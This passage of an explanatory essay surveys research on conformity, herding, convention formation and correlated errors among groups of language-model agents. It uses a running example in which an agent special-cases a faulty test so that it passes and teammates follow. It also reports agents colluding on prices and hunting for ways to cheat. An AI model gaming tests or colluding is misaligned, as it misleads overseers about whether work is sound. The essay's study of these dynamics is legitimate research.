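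The letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won far more often, partly because some models already favoured certain letters. With the whole alphabet available, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly began with A, and their groups always settled on it. But a group could also develop a bias that its members didn't have. When the only choices were Q and M, no model showed a statistically significant preference on its first move. Yet M won all 40 runs with each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude.

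### Three rounds by hand

The choices that Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded for Llama 3.1 show where this bias comes from. In the first round, an agent picks M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The four possible combinations of the agent's choice and its partner's (QQ, QM, MQ and MM) are therefore about equally likely.

An agent that matched its partner keeps its letter about 99% of the time. After a failed match, an agent that played Q switches to M 95.1% of the time, and one that played M switches to Q 99.5% of the time. Two agents that failed together and met again would therefore swap letters and fail again about 95% of the time. Averaged over the four outcomes, the chance of M in the second round is (95.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 99.0)/4, or 48.7%, which is still close to even.

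After the second round there are eight likely histories, and the agents now lean towards M. An agent that matched on Q and then failed with Q against M switches to M 93.6% of the time, while one that matched on M and then failed with M against Q switches to Q only 84.1% of the time. The lean is larger among agents that have failed twice. Those that played Q and then M pick M 54.9% of the time, and those that played M and then Q pick M 84.8% of the time. If the agents treated the letters alike, these last two figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to almost 140%.

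The average over all eight histories is 56.3%. Agents that failed twice account for almost four fifths of the shift away from an even split. From then on the shift reinforces itself, because agents meet M more often, succeed with it more often, and keep what succeeds.

A safety test that questioned one agent with an empty memory would have missed the bias, because it appears only in how the model responds to certain histories, and those histories arise only when agents interact. The bias does not seem to depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant, since a version of Llama 3.1 without that training developed a bias as early as its second game. That version was much less likely to keep a successful name and drop a failed one, so the assistant version may have learned this habit in later training.

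The effect persisted with reworded prompts and with random strings instead of letters, which partly answers the criticism that models may recognize such games from their training data.

### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced a **committed minority** of agents that always played the other name. They looked for the smallest minority that could convert everyone else.

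A simplified example shows how a minority can do this. Suppose each ordinary agent plays whichever name most of its last five partners used, in a large group where 25% of members are committed to the new name. At first, about 10% of the ordinary agents happen to meet the new name at least three times in five games. They adopt it, which raises its share of all choices to 33%. More agents then meet it that often, and its share rises to 40%, then 49%, and soon everyone uses it. With a committed minority of 15%, the same process stalls when the new name has a share of about 20%. The tipping point for these simplified agents is a committed minority of just under 17%.

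Real models vary much more. The table shows the results for Q and M. M is the stronger name, meaning that groups tend to settle on it by themselves.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

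In an experiment with people published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found a tipping point of about 25%. Claude's figure is close to that, but the other models' figures differ too much for a single threshold to apply to agents. A Llama 3.1 group that began in agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed members, while a Llama 2 group abandoned M only when two thirds of its members were committed to Q. Each figure comes from only three to ten runs, and the models are now old, so the spread is more informative than any single figure.

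### Why the size of the group matters

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how these biases change as groups grow. Querying a language model for every move in a huge group would be impractical, but an agent that chooses between two names and remembers five games can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers therefore recorded the model's probability of choosing each name after every possible history and used those probabilities to run simulations. According to Quadir, who described the work for City St George's, University of London, the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

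The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Interaction strengthened a preference that individual agents already had in some cases, created one in others, and could also reverse one. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with similar individual preferences could also reach different group norms. Individual agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

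The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and every run with a thousand. In a small group, a few chance early matches can lead the agents to settle on either word before the model's preference has much effect. These chance effects average out as the group grows, so the preferred word wins. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

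Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with one equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the sum counts those that arrive. When all agents agree on either word, departures and arrivals balance, but the balance may be unstable, so that a small disturbance grows. For most combinations, agreement on the weaker word was either unstable or stable but impossible for a large group to reach from empty memories. In two cases with Llama, large groups never agreed.

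Pilot tests with a handful of agents could therefore mislead a company that plans to run thousands. The trial might end well by luck or be too small for a reversal to appear.

### From harmless names to harmful norms

None of these groups did anything wrong, because any name would do. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group chooses, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values. A team that tolerates cheating has a norm that harms someone, and its differences from the naming game limit what one can infer from the game about such a team.

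The most important difference is that an agent in the naming game loses 50 points whenever it fails to match its partner. If A cheats and D doesn't, D loses nothing except whatever it loses by failing the test. Committed minorities also get their influence from the mismatch penalty, because agents who keep the old name lose points whenever they are paired with a member of the minority. Honest and cheating teammates don't impose this penalty on each other, so the tipping points in the table can't be applied to the spread of either cheating or honesty.

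Agents in the naming game had evidence of what their partners did, but no one told them what others approved of, and they didn't know they belonged to a group. In Bicchieri's terms, they had at most empirical expectations, which are enough for a convention. The game therefore doesn't show whether agents respond to approval, which is the part of the norm view that most clearly separates it from inference.

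De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to the harmful case. They removed the reward for matching and used opinions instead of arbitrary names. At each step, the program showed one agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two positions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, one formula described the answers well in almost every case. The chance that an agent supports the first position is

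P = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1),

where m is the first position's lead among the group, from −1 to 1, h is the agent's own lean, and β measures how strongly the agent reacts to both. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and the lean h is 0.2. An agent then supports the first position 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 4% of the time when they all oppose it. A large group that starts out opposed will stay that way, with about 94% of its members supporting a position that each would lean against in an evenly divided group. If h rises to 0.3, an agent whose peers all oppose the first position still supports it only about 6% of the time, but this is enough for the group's opposition to collapse. With β at 2, the opposition can last only if h is below about 0.27.

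For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the trapped side of this boundary, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. Temporary pressure could also trap a group. When 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and argued for "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification", the group switched to that position and kept it after they left. On energy, 225 stubborn agents shifted the group away from renewables, but only while they were present. De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" narrowly, for any group that ends up opposed to the position it would reach from an even split.

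These agents conformed on questions of value although they had nothing to gain by agreeing, as the norm view would predict. But an agent might also treat 49 opposing answers as evidence that its own is wrong. In addition, no instruction forbade either position. The naming game and the opinion experiments make it plausible that a group of agents could get stuck in a bad practice that few of them would have started. They do not measure how readily an agent will follow its group in doing something its instructions prohibit.

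## The view that agents act alike because they are alike

Even if D had never opened the record, it would have read the same instructions as A, seen the same test fail, and run on the same weights. If A responded to the faulty test by adding a line for March 2026, D might well have done the same. The repository would then contain the cheat twice, without D having copied it from A.

Copies of a model in the same situation are equally likely to make a given choice, though their behavior can differ because chance plays a part in each word they produce. If a model facing the March test adds the special case 80% of the time, four copies with no contact will all add it in 41% of trials. Anyone who read only the finished code would think the team had a settled habit. If the four reached the test at different times, the cheat would seem to spread from one copy to the next.

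Human colleagues differ in upbringing, training and temperament, so when they all do the same odd thing, it is natural to guess that they influenced one another. Copies of a model have no such differences, so the likeness view can explain their agreement without influence. If that view is right, deleting A's entry would leave D's behaviour unchanged, while repairing the test or using a different model could change it a great deal.

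De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much agreement can arise in this way. Copies of a small open model filled a square grid, each in the state "yes" or "no". At each step the program told one agent the states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like. De Nobili fitted the answers to the formula

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2(h + Jk),

where P is the chance of a yes, k is the number of neighbours at yes minus the number at no, J is the pull of each neighbour, and h is the model's own preference for yes. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for opinions has the same shape. In all three models tested, h was much larger than J. For Llama 3.1 8B, at the least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. An agent whose four neighbours all say no then has log-odds of 2(2.8 − 1.4), or 2.8, and still answers yes about 94% of the time. The grid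 becomes nearly unanimous, and the neighbours have little to do with it.

De Nobili's agents had no incentive to consider their neighbours' choices, and the models were small. De Marzo and colleagues found that the group had a much stronger influence when they asked about opinions. The relative effects of similarity and influence therefore depend on the model and the question.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

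Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance". In one of its examples, an early trial in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 named a new git branch "mvp-game-loop". The agents had all come online at the same time, so they probably weren't copying each other. An agent that saw the name was already taken would also have had a reason to choose a different one.

In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents within a run might have seen one another's titles, but separate runs shared only the model and the set-up, so influence can't explain why the title recurred across runs.

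Other cases are less clear. Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and over half built either ray tracers, which simulate light to draw images, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could talk to one another, so some may have picked up the idea from a teammate. A count of what agents build when they work alone would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

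In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. The agents could not have discussed this plan, but each extra request made the queue harder to get through, which gave the others a reason to send more. Economists call this congestion, and it can happen without imitation.

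Influence is most plausible among the sellers. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximize its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, where they could still influence one another by responding to posted prices. Likeness may also have contributed, since identical sellers with identical costs could arrive at the same price separately. A run without the board would show how much it mattered.

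Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

### Alike compared with what?

Anthropic gives no figures for people doing the same tasks, so it is hard to tell how unusual the agents' similarity is. The same difficulty arises in a dispute over open-ended writing. For each of many open-ended requests, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

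Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, argue that Jiang and colleagues used too easy a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same request with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

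Some of the effect remained, because the original pairs from the same request passed that score two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected their own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across their twelve topics, and neither team collected answers from people, who might also choose rivers.

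### Reciting a known experiment

The agents are also alike in that their models were trained on many of the same books and papers, including research on how groups form conventions. This could explain the naming game results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing results from their training data, which researchers call data leakage.

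To test the idea, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the rules resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer models, but still many, correctly predicted the outcome. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognize its structure. A completely new game might help, but then researchers would also need to know how people behave in it. Barrie and Törnberg point out that studies of people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

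Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation cuts an agent's list of names down to the matching one after a success, which makes repetition trivial. The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is standard in naming games, and that what needs explaining is agreement across the whole group, not within a pair. Different pairs settle on different names, so the group would never agree if every agent simply kept its first successful name.

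On leakage, the reply argues that prior knowledge can't tell an agent which letter will win, because the letters are equally good. It also reports that eight models, each asked five times whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, always answered one opponent, so they did not seem to have recognized a population experiment. It adds that agents following a memorized script would not have let committed minorities overturn a name.

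The reply convincingly explains which name wins and how a group can switch to another. It doesn't rule out that the agents' habit of repeating a success comes partly from reading about such games in training, but Flint Ashery and colleagues say this wouldn't matter. That seems right for the question of whether agents influence each other. An agent that learned the habit from a textbook still responds to what its partner played, and researchers can confirm this by giving it a different history. Leakage from the training data matters more for how far the result generalizes, because a model might follow its partners in a game it recognizes and behave differently in a code repository.

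### The reflection problem

Barrie and Törnberg's phrase "observationally equivalent" means that two different processes would produce the same evidence. Social scientists have long had this difficulty with human groups, and Manski (1993) called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

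Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, separates three reasons why members of a group might behave alike:

- **Endogenous interactions:** a member's behaviour depends on how the others behave. D cheats because its teammates have cheated.
- **Contextual interactions:** a member's behaviour depends on what the others are like. D cheats because it works among agents with a certain role, whatever they have done.
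- **Correlated effects:** the members have similar characteristics or face similar surroundings. D and A run on the same model and encounter the same faulty test.

Suppose 80% of the agents in one team cheat and 10% in another. Members of the first team are then, on average, 70 points more likely to cheat, so an analyst who uses each team's rate to predict its members' behaviour will find a perfect relationship. This would be true whatever the cause, because a team's rate is the average of its members' behaviour. Manski remarks that a researcher who relies on such data to claim influence "cannot be proved wrong".

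The order of events is only limited evidence that A influenced D. D cheated after A did, but D may have reached the March test later. Manski notes that using the group's earlier behaviour solves the problem only if the researcher already knows how long influence takes to have an effect.

Comparing agents that read the record with agents that didn't can also mislead, because the readers may have been different to begin with. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises this possibility about the July 2026 incident, in which agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. It also notes that failures can spread from agent to agent or come from something in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository.

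The distinction has practical consequences. Manski gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. The tutoring also helps the other pupils if their achievement depends on that of their classmates, but not if pupils do equally well only because they have the same teachers. Likewise, correcting A's entry would improve D's work only if A had influenced D.

### Experiments that can show influence

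Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) lists controlled experiments with random assignment among the main sources of evidence on social influence. These experiments suit agents well because researchers can rerun an identical agent at will.

**Random exposure** means letting chance decide what each agent sees. Suppose a researcher starts 200 copies of D and, by coin toss, puts A's accepted entry in the record for about half of them. If 70% of the exposed copies cheat and 55% of the others do, the entry raised cheating by 15 percentage points. An observer who saw only the exposed group might blame A for all the cheating, although most of the copies that cheated would have done so without seeing the entry.

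The 55% in this example is a **no-contact baseline**, the rate at which agents do something without seeing what others did. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), another naming-game study, used 2,000 separate prompts with no memory to check whether the model already favoured some letters. A baseline should match the group's experience in everything but contact. An agent that has failed the March test five times may be more likely to cheat than one that has just started, even if both work alone. If the group's agents have been struggling for hours and the baseline agents have not, the comparison will count the effects of failure as influence.

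Researchers can also run **parallel groups**, which start out identical and have no contact with one another. If each group becomes uniform but different groups settle on different choices, the agents' likeness alone can't explain the uniformity. Claude's naming games fit this pattern, since groups settled on M in only 65% of them. If 24 agents each independently chose M at that rate, all of them would choose it in only about one run in 30,000.

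Agents may have influenced one another even when every parallel group reaches the same result. In the Llama 3.1 groups, which all settled on the same name, agents reached agreement by responding to one another, while the model's tendencies determined which name they chose. Likeness and influence can therefore both be necessary to an outcome, and it makes little sense to ask what share of it each caused.

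The most precise of these designs **changes one label** and leaves everything else as it was. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this with people on a news site. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Readers tended to go along with ratings the researchers had raised but to correct ones they had lowered. Vaid has applied the method to agents by varying the acceptance label.

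For the payroll team, a researcher could show D the same entry from A, marked accepted in some runs and rejected in others. D would see how the cheat works either way, so any consistent difference in its behavior would be due to the label. Randomizing only whether D sees the entry can't separate the effect of learning a working method from the effect of learning what a teammate did, because the entry reveals both. The researcher could also put the same text in an unsigned file to test whether it matters that it came from a teammate.

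Proof that agents influence one another does not establish whether they are drawing inferences or following a norm. Manski similarly distinguishes people who copy because they think others know better from people who copy because they prefer to match, and expects new information to change only the first kind of copying.

### What agreement among copies is worth

Suppose ten copies of one model review a piece of code that is, beforehand, equally likely to be sound or flawed, and all ten approve it. Each copy judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the code is sound or not. One approval makes the odds 4 to 1 that the code is sound. If the copies made mistakes independently, ten approvals would make the odds 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one.

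But suppose that in nine cases out of ten, the copies all reach the same verdict for the same reason, and only in the tenth do they judge independently. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or 73.1%. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2¹⁰, or 18.0%. Ten approvals give odds of only 4.06 to 1, hardly better than the 4 to 1 from one approval. One more approval from an equally accurate reviewer with unrelated errors would raise the odds to about 16 to 1.

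Errors can be this closely related in practice. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that N such answers are worth:

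N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Thirty answers are worth 1.10 independent ones, and adding more copies barely changes this, since the limit is 1/0.906. Teams of thirty typically reduced a single agent's error by just 1.7%. None of the agents had communicated, so likeness alone was responsible.

Using different models helps, but often less than one would hope. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between answers from different models, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Panels of models that judge other models' work do somewhat better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a ten-judge panel was worth about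 3.5. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. More accurate models may therefore make a mixed panel less independent.

Discussion can make agents agree more without making their answers better. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the agents shared from the start barely changed.

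## Do herds of agents go wrong, and do they recover?

Cascade theory predicts that a group whose members sensibly copy each other can settle on a wrong choice, and that a little new evidence can reverse it. Researchers have tested this with language models in two ways. Some write the majority's answers themselves and observe how one model responds. Others let the agents' own choices build up in a record that later agents read, so an early mistake can spread or fade.

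### A majority written in advance

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a test built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six scripted agents have all given the same wrong answer. The largest models from five families gave up a correct first answer on 23.5% of questions on average. The rate was 31.3% when the six agents had been right in earlier rounds, which gave the model a reason to trust them.

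The highest rate, 47.2%, came from the reverse arrangement, in which the six were wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last one. This figure measures distrust of the group, because the model abandons a correct answer when a group with a bad record gives the same answer. Weng and colleagues nevertheless count it as conformity.

Models differed widely in how often they gave up a correct answer when faced with six wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 did so 95.3% of the time, the 72-billion version 28.9%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 10.0%. When asked afterwards about cases in which they had gone along with the others, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260. An agent's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it agreed. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date.

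### When an error lasts

A group can recover from poor choices even if it is full of conformists. According to van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a group locks in on the worse of two options only if the probability that the next person chooses it is at least as high as its share of past choices.

Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but by accident 95% of the first hundred do. The next hundred give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, so 55% choose it, halfway between 15% and 95%. The worse option's overall share drops to 75%. In the third hundred, 45% choose it, which brings the share down to 65%. The share keeps falling towards 15%, even though the crowd strongly influences each new group.

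An error can last only if a majority leads to a larger majority. In the formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to agents' opinions, this happens only when β, which measures how strongly agents react to the group, is above 1 and the agents' own lean towards the other side is weak enough. With β at 2 and no lean either way, the next agent adopts the majority opinion 60% of the time when 55% of agents hold it, and 69% of the time when 60% hold it.

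BenchForm measures only one point on this curve, the response to a unanimous group. The average conformity rate of 23.5% suggests that a wrong answer would soon disappear among such models, at least on questions they can answer correctly alone. Qwen2 7B's rate of 95.3% is high enough that a wrong answer might persist.

De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of agents sometimes recover and sometimes stay stuck. They tested groups of Gemma 3 27B on a pair of opinions where groups could get stuck, with most agents starting on the disfavoured side, the one the group would not choose from an even split. Some groups recovered when 70% of the agents started there, but almost none did at 90%. The researchers then tested each of nine models on 20 random pairs, with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured side. Their formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed there from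 those on which they recovered. Tests with 20 to 500 agents suggest that larger groups don't recover more easily, because the majority's pull held steady or grew with group size while the model's own lean weakened.

### The Music Lab

In the best-known human experiment on this question, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download any they liked. They ran several copies of the website, which they called worlds. In an independent world, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In eight others, they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment arranged the songs randomly in a grid, and the second listed them with the most popular at the top.

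Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly in the others, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of success.

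These results made the Music Lab famous as a demonstration of herding, but van de Rijt found that the herds were correcting themselves. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking from the independent world. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds, and by the second half it was nearly as close as if participants had ignored the counts. He suggests that the first participants, who could try only a few of 48 unknown songs, often missed the best ones, and that later participants helped correct these errors by using the counts to decide what to try, finding better songs and downloading them.

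People had more trouble when researchers gave them false counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in a music market with 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Yet van de Rijt's reanalysis found that whenever the inversion had favoured the worse of two songs, that song's advantage later shrank. He also ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, and the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

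### The same market with language models

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt this market for agents. A music program generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about them in training. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles from the list, read their lyrics, and said whether it would recommend each song. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

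For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents in an independent world chose songs without seeing the counts. Another 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of these, agents saw the counts but the titles were in random order, which the researchers call weak influence. In the other eight, agents saw the counts and the most recommended songs came first, which the researchers call strong influence. The agents exchanged no messages.

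An early lead in such a world is based on very little evidence. The first 30 agents read 120 sets of lyrics in total, an average of 2.5 readings per song, and a song that no agent picks can't gain a recommendation, however good it is.

### Three measures

The researchers compare each song's share of all recommendations across worlds. A market with three songs and two influence worlds illustrates this comparison.

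| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First influence world | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Second influence world | 80% | 10% | 10% |

**Divergence** measures how far the song shares in an influence world are from those in the independent world. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all songs, where p is a song's share under influence and q is its independent share. For the first influence world, this is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.34. The second has a divergence of 0.20, and identical shares would give 0.

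**Unpredictability** is the average difference in a song's share between influence worlds. Songs 1 and 2 each differ by 60 percentage points and song 3 by none, so the average is 40. If both worlds had ended at 20%, 70% and 10%, divergence would still be 0.34 but unpredictability would be zero. The counts would then have moved every group to the same new shares, regardless of chance early choices.

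The **self-correction** measure follows van de Rijt in comparing the first and second halves of a world's recommendations. Suppose the first influence world recorded 100 recommendations. Songs 1, 2 and 3 got 2, 42 and 6 of the first 50, then 18, 28 and 4 of the second 50. The rank correlation with the independent world, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, rises from −0.5 to 0.5. This counts as self-correction even though song 2 is still far ahead of song 1, the leader in the independent world.

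### How far the agents strayed

Under both weak and strong influence, every model's recommendations diverged from those it made independently. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The gap narrowed because ranking the songs affected people much more than it affected agents.

The five models that reason in text before they answer did much better than the eight that don't, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ranked, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

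Unpredictability followed a similar pattern. With ranked lists, shares varied between worlds about 8.6 times as much as they would by chance between independent groups. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence, but every model was more unpredictable than people under weak influence.

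The results didn't depend on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the models' answers. But when agents could assess 12 songs instead of four, divergence under strong influence fell in all 13 models, from 1.19 to 0.75 on average.

### Whether they came back

Among people, the match with the independent ranking improved by an average of 0.14 under weak influence and 0.085 under strong influence. Among agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

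A group can show zero change because it barely left its independent ranking and has little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues also made a comparison that helps test this explanation. They correlated songs' final shares with their independent shares, and the choices of the first 30 agents with those of all later agents.

| Population | Match with independent choices: weak, strong | Match between first 30 and later: weak, strong |
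|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74, 0.56 | 0.32, 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.87, 0.93 |

The right-hand column overstates how much the early agents influenced the rest. Copies of a model tend to favor the same songs, and even without counts their recommendations were far more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. The choices of 30 copies would therefore predict those of the next 690 fairly well without any influence. But if shared taste were the whole explanation, the final shares would also match the independent ones. They nearly do for reasoning models, but for the other models the two correlations are far apart. The gap is most extreme for Gemma 3 4B, whose first 30 agents predicted the rest almost perfectly under strong influence (0.998), while its independent choices hardly predicted them (0.12).

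The weaker models formed herds around accidental early leaders and mostly stayed with them across a sequence of 720 agents. The reasoning models went wrong less but didn't reliably correct their errors. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the models might still recover in longer sequences.

### Why the human figures are only a rough guide

The "nine times the human benchmark" figure compares two experiments that differed in many ways, so it doesn't isolate how agents differ from people. People listened to real bands, sampled as many songs as they wished and downloaded some for themselves, whereas agents read machine-written lyrics, always assessed four songs and recommended some to others. People in the weak-influence worlds also saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment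 with people.

People favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most of the models didn't. This difference probably makes the agents look better than they should, because some of the human herding under strong influence may have come from reluctance to scroll.

The experiment can't show that herding left anyone worse off. No song was objectively best, and the independent world records a model's own taste. Agents had to say whether they would recommend a song to others, and what others have liked is reasonable evidence on that question. The experiment does show that groups moved away from the choices their members would have made separately, for reasons that depended on who happened to go first.

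### Does a more capable model herd less?

In the song market, models with higher scores on a general intelligence index diverged less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Weng and colleagues likewise found that larger models kept more of their correct answers. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found that larger models in three families tended to follow the majority more, although the effect was pronounced in only one family.

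Part of the disagreement disappears when one compares the same models. De Marzo and colleagues and Hashemi and colleagues both tested the 12-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 3. The larger version herded more in the song market too, so size alone evidently doesn't protect a model from herding. Under strong influence, the match between its final shares and its independent ones was only 0.18, compared with 0.43 for the smaller version.

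Reasoning seems a better candidate for what helps agents resist influence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3.1, run without reasoning, have almost the same index score, yet under strong influence the match with their independent choices was 0.63 for R1 and only 0.32 for V3.1. But GPT-5 nano also reasons, and its match was only 0.39. De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so their agents had little chance to benefit from it.

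The tasks also differ. A strong model can work out the answer to a BenchForm question, and an agent can read a song's lyrics. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw only a list of other agents' opinions, on questions without a right answer. More ability may help an agent resist the group when it has something to check, but otherwise may only make it respond more faithfully to the list.

### Copying with a score

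In the search game studied by He and colleagues, 16 agents looked for the highest point of a hidden landscape on a 101-by-101 grid. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a spot, learned its exact score, and saw the past choices and scores of three neighbours. All the language-model agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

He and colleagues count a move as copying if it lands within three units of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, the agents copied in 77% of moves, or 86% when the prompt told them to start at random. People playing the original version of the game copied in 54%. But frequent copying doesn't necessarily lower earnings, since the two purpose-built Bayesian programs that earned the most copied in 74% and 75% of moves.

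Copying was most strongly linked to reward among the programs, where individuals that copied more also earned more, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation was 0.69 for people and 0.25 for the language models, or 0.42 with a random start. These correlations are He and colleagues' evidence that the models copied with little regard to payoff, but the measure is indirect. It doesn't record whether an agent moved towards its most successful neighbour, and it counts an agent as copying when the agent stays on a good spot that a neighbour has also found.

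The model's worst mistake came on the first move, before agents could copy each other. Without an instruction to start at random, agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so sixteen agents gathered only as much evidence as one. Adding that one-sentence instruction to the prompt raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, and groups came within a point of the maximum in 62–76% of games, up from 25–54%. The agents' similarity and their copying made each other's effects worse here, because agents that start in the same place have nothing new to learn from their neighbours.

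### What this means for the inference view

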